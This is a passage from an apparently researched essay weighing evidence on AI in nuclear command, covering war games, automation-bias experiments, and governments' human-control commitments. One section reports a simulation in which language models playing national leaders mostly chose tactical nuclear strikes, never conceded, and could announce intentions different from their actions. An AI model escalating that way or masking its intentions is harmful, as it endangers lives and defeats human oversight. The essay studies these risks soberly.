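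Hruby and Miller's paper discusses Cox and Williams by name. According to Hruby and Miller, the pair proposed banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody could recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller would ban all fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood, partly because they think a broader ban would be easier to verify. Lin is skeptical of any agreement to limit military AI because an inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running.

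Lin, who doesn't name Cox and Williams, also argues that the risk of AI depends on the forces it serves. For example, a warning error matters more if a country has missiles in fixed silos and may feel forced to launch them on warning. Lin considers a use safer if mistakes do little harm, industry is developing something similar, and people have time to check the results against a clear right answer. It also helps if people can work without the AI and limit the damage when it fails. Counting bombers in satellite images does well by these tests, while warning of a missile attack does badly because time is short and a mistake could be catastrophic.

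Horowitz, who doesn't name Cox and Williams either, argues that a state's willingness to automate depends above all on how confident it is in its second-strike forces. A confident state has little reason to accept a dangerous use of AI for the sake of speed. A state that fears losing its weapons may be tempted to automate, and Horowitz mentions North Korea and possibly Pakistan. Autocrats may also be tempted because they distrust the soldiers who would have to carry out a launch order. If Horowitz is right, the states most likely to follow Cox and Williams's rule are those confident in their forces, which have the least reason to break it. Better American surveillance could also make a rival more likely to automate.

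Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, objects that arguments like these treat all states alike. In his view, it matters most who holds the new technology, including AI. The United States and its allies want to preserve the existing order, so an advantage for them would probably reinforce stability. Russia and China want to change it and might use an advantage to attack an American ally, starting a war that could turn nuclear. Kroenig notes that Moscow initiated 13 of its 17 Cold War crises with nuclear-armed opponents. He also rejects the idea that a threatened state must "use it or lose it," because a government in a crisis has options other than starting a nuclear war or waiting to be disarmed.

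Kroenig is right that the choice is rarely so stark, and that a state's aims affect what it does with a new weapon. But while he finds it "extremely difficult to imagine" the United States using such an advantage to attack Russia or China, their leaders may find it easier. If they do, an American lead in AI could still give them a reason to prepare to launch their missiles more quickly.

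## What experiments, war games and government practice show

Cox and Williams wrote against the prevailing expert view. In the year their article appeared, Michal Onderco and Madeline Zutt published a survey of 85 experts from around the world. Schwartz and Horowitz report that a large majority thought emerging technologies such as AI increase the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

A survey of opinion can't show who is right, and the main experiments don't settle it either. They mostly test Cox and Williams's condition that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, and don't measure whether better warning, communications or verification would make a nuclear crisis safer.

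### The temptation to automate

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether handing control of a nuclear launch to a computer makes a threat more believable and more effective. They started from the problem that carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent could be suicidal, so the opponent may not believe it. A leader who hands the launch to a computer gives up the chance to back out, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

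Every respondent read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. At first, Vladimir Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces, but did not mention nuclear weapons. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used either. In one form of this threat, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

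In a September 2023 experiment with 800 UK adults, automating Russia's threat added 12.3 percentage points to the perceived chance that Russia would carry it out. With automation, 20 percent of participants strongly opposed defying Putin, compared with 10.9 percent without it.

The wording may have contributed to this result, because one sentence said that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, while a real system might let a human override it. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence when they surveyed about 1,060 more adults in February 2024. Automation still made a launch seem more likely, but its effect on willingness to defy the threat was no longer statistically significant.

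In October 2024, they put the same scenario to 117 members of Parliament, who each read both forms of the nuclear threat. The MPs estimated the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent in both cases, but they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. The table shows what changed when an AI system controlled the launch instead of Putin.

| Respondents | Perceived chance of launch | Willingness to defy the threat | Perceived risk of accidental launch |
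|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower | More than 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 UK adults, 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Nine points amounts to only ten or eleven MPs, and the average answer on the full seven-point scale moved by 0.18. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify, but they did not test either explanation.

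Cox and Williams reject automated launch, so these results don't count against any use of AI that they recommend. The results do show that a government might gain something by automating launch. The gain looks modest among the politicians, whose reactions would matter most. It could be smaller still in a real crisis, where the target might suspect a bluff. Nuclear threats also had a drawback, whether or not a computer controlled the launch, because they made the British public more supportive of military spending.

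Fear can lead to automation too. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran war games with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power in a territorial crisis with an equal rival. Some teams learned that the rival had found a way to cut off their ability to launch. Many of their players said this made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some teams planned to automate retaliation or give lower commanders authority to launch. One said it would "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces, using the Soviet system's nickname.

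The war games were about cyberattacks, not AI, though the paper cites Cox and Williams in a note on whether new technologies encourage restraint. The games indirectly support Cox and Williams's proposal to use AI to find and repair flaws in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Such repairs could remove one motive for automating a launch.

### Confident attackers

Schneider and colleagues also gave some teams a cyber weapon, or "exploit," that could disable the rival's nuclear command system. Having an exploit was more dangerous than having a weakness. No team used nuclear weapons in the opening scenario. In a second scenario, the rival had invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. This time, 21 percent of the teams with an exploit and no weakness of their own launched a nuclear attack, as did 11 percent of the teams with both. No team without an exploit did so. These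 percentages represent few teams, since only 9 percent of all teams, or about ten at most, used nuclear weapons.

Most teams with an exploit used it in the second scenario, often to support conventional strikes on the rival's nuclear forces. According to the instructions, the exploit would probably work, but nobody knew for how long. Players tended to focus on the exploit's likely success. About 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

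Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The teams also faced no live opponent, and only 16 percent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The games are therefore better evidence of how confidence affects a plan than of how often a real cabinet would launch.

This matters for Cox and Williams's argument because attackers could use AI to find such exploits. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so that attackers cannot be confident of disabling them. Schneider (2026) adds that highly centralized command nodes make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A state that used AI to merge all its warning data in one place could create such a target.

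### Whether people can check the machine

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) tested automation bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance leveled off among those with the most knowledge and experience.

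Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often. They were nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested as when it was described as still in testing. This difference hardly affected the public. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and cautiously suggest that military training helps.

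At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. An officer looking at an ambiguous missile warning might be closer to the public's position than to the cadets'.

The experiment also differed from nuclear warning in how often the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues made the advice inaccurate in half of the conditions that included it, whereas a good warning system might go years without an obvious mistake. They cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make more automation bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. If that holds for nuclear warning, the accuracy Cox and Williams hope for would make their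 human check less reliable.

Trusting an automated system too little can also be deadly. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### Language models as national leaders

In the King's College London simulation reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, with no human players. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their makers have all since released newer models, which might behave differently.

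The models played 21 games. On each turn, each side assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

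If each side of each game is counted separately, Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons 86 percent of the time, Gemini 79 percent and GPT-5.2 64 percent. AI Frontiers reported a higher figure, 95 percent, because it counted each crisis in which either side used them. Each model played only 14 sides, so a single game could change its percentage by about seven points.

All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice. None of the models chose any of the eight concession options, even when losing.

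GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in all of its games with a deadline. Payne concludes that a model can look safe under one time frame and become dangerous under another. That is worrying for any use of AI in nuclear decisions, because the decisions AI might speed up are the ones with the shortest deadlines. But the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario.

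The simulation supports Cox and Williams's refusal to let AI make the decision. It provides less evidence about decision support, because no human received the models' advice and chose whether to follow it. Humans also didn't play the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a 2024 study in which Lamparth and colleagues found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

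War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls Payne's work more careful than most of the headlines about it. It says it is sweeping to claim that such games prove AI will necessarily create new paths to escalation. A better test of decision support would put people in a crisis with and without an AI adviser and compare their choices. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more war games of this general kind, to learn how AI influences "real people making hard decisions."

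### How far AI has entered nuclear command

Some of the best public evidence on whether AI is "unavoidable" comes from an unclassified workshop in February 2025 with 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), participants broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly early warning and signal processing.

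The workshop report's main American example is software that combines data from several command centers for early warning, which it describes as "classic", or rule-based, AI. The report says the United States was "likely exploring" machine learning, and that it was unclear whether the country was considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The report offers little public evidence that Cox and Williams's prediction has come true in the warning system itself, unless rule-based software counts as AI.

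The workshop also suggested that governments still have a choice. Much of the American system was too old to support AI without modernization, which was at an early stage. Participants knew of no US guidance for deciding where to use AI, or for comparing it with other ways to achieve the same result. For example, a government could give its leaders more time by changing its nuclear doctrine instead of its software.

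US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, is more enthusiastic. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes two of its commanders. In October 2024, one said that advanced AI and data analysis "provide decision advantage and improve our deterrence posture," and mentioned closer integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities. In March 2026, Richard Correll told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data.

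Correll's remark covers a whole headquarters and doesn't identify any warning or launch system, so it is compatible with Scharre and Depp's report that nuclear uses of AI were a lower priority at the Pentagon. Staff can use AI heavily for analysis while the nuclear systems themselves change slowly. Arms Control Association director Kimball, who doesn't name Cox and Williams, worries more about the plan for integration, because if conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, a cyberattack on one could look like an attack on the other.

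### What governments have promised

Governments have made more commitments to human control since Cox and Williams wrote, but these commitments differ in scope. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" appears to extend this commitment to early warning and decision support.

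The November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping was narrower. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." A leader who decided alone, based on a warning that only AI had assessed, would arguably satisfy that wording. Still, the statement committed China to the principle jointly with the United States.

In its defense authorization law for fiscal 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. As quoted in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the policy doesn't specify which software the military may install.

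The Trump administration has maintained the principle, saying in May 2026 that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. Russia said in its own 2026 report that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control, which brings the total to seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea. Horowitz thinks North Korea is one of the countries that may be most tempted to automate.

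Governments that accept the principle of human control have not agreed on what it means. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons in general, puts a human "in the loop" if an operator must select and authorize specific targets. If the operator can only step in to stop the system, the human is "on the loop." Russia objects to putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, international law doesn't clearly define them. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and were not discussing how to enforce the principle.

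In December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that put human control into practice and rule out systems that decide on nuclear use by themselves. But the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus.

Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient," and proposes that states also keep AI for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority and not use AI to select nuclear targets. The ban on target selection would probably go further than Cox and Williams's rule.

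Rules of this kind would at least give inspectors something definite to check, if governments allowed inspections. For now, the public record consists mostly of promises, testimony and unclassified workshops. These show what governments are willing to say about human control, but not whether an officer on duty could recognize a false alarm after software had combined the sensor data, or how much time the procedures would allow for trying. Answering those questions would require access to systems that are largely secret.
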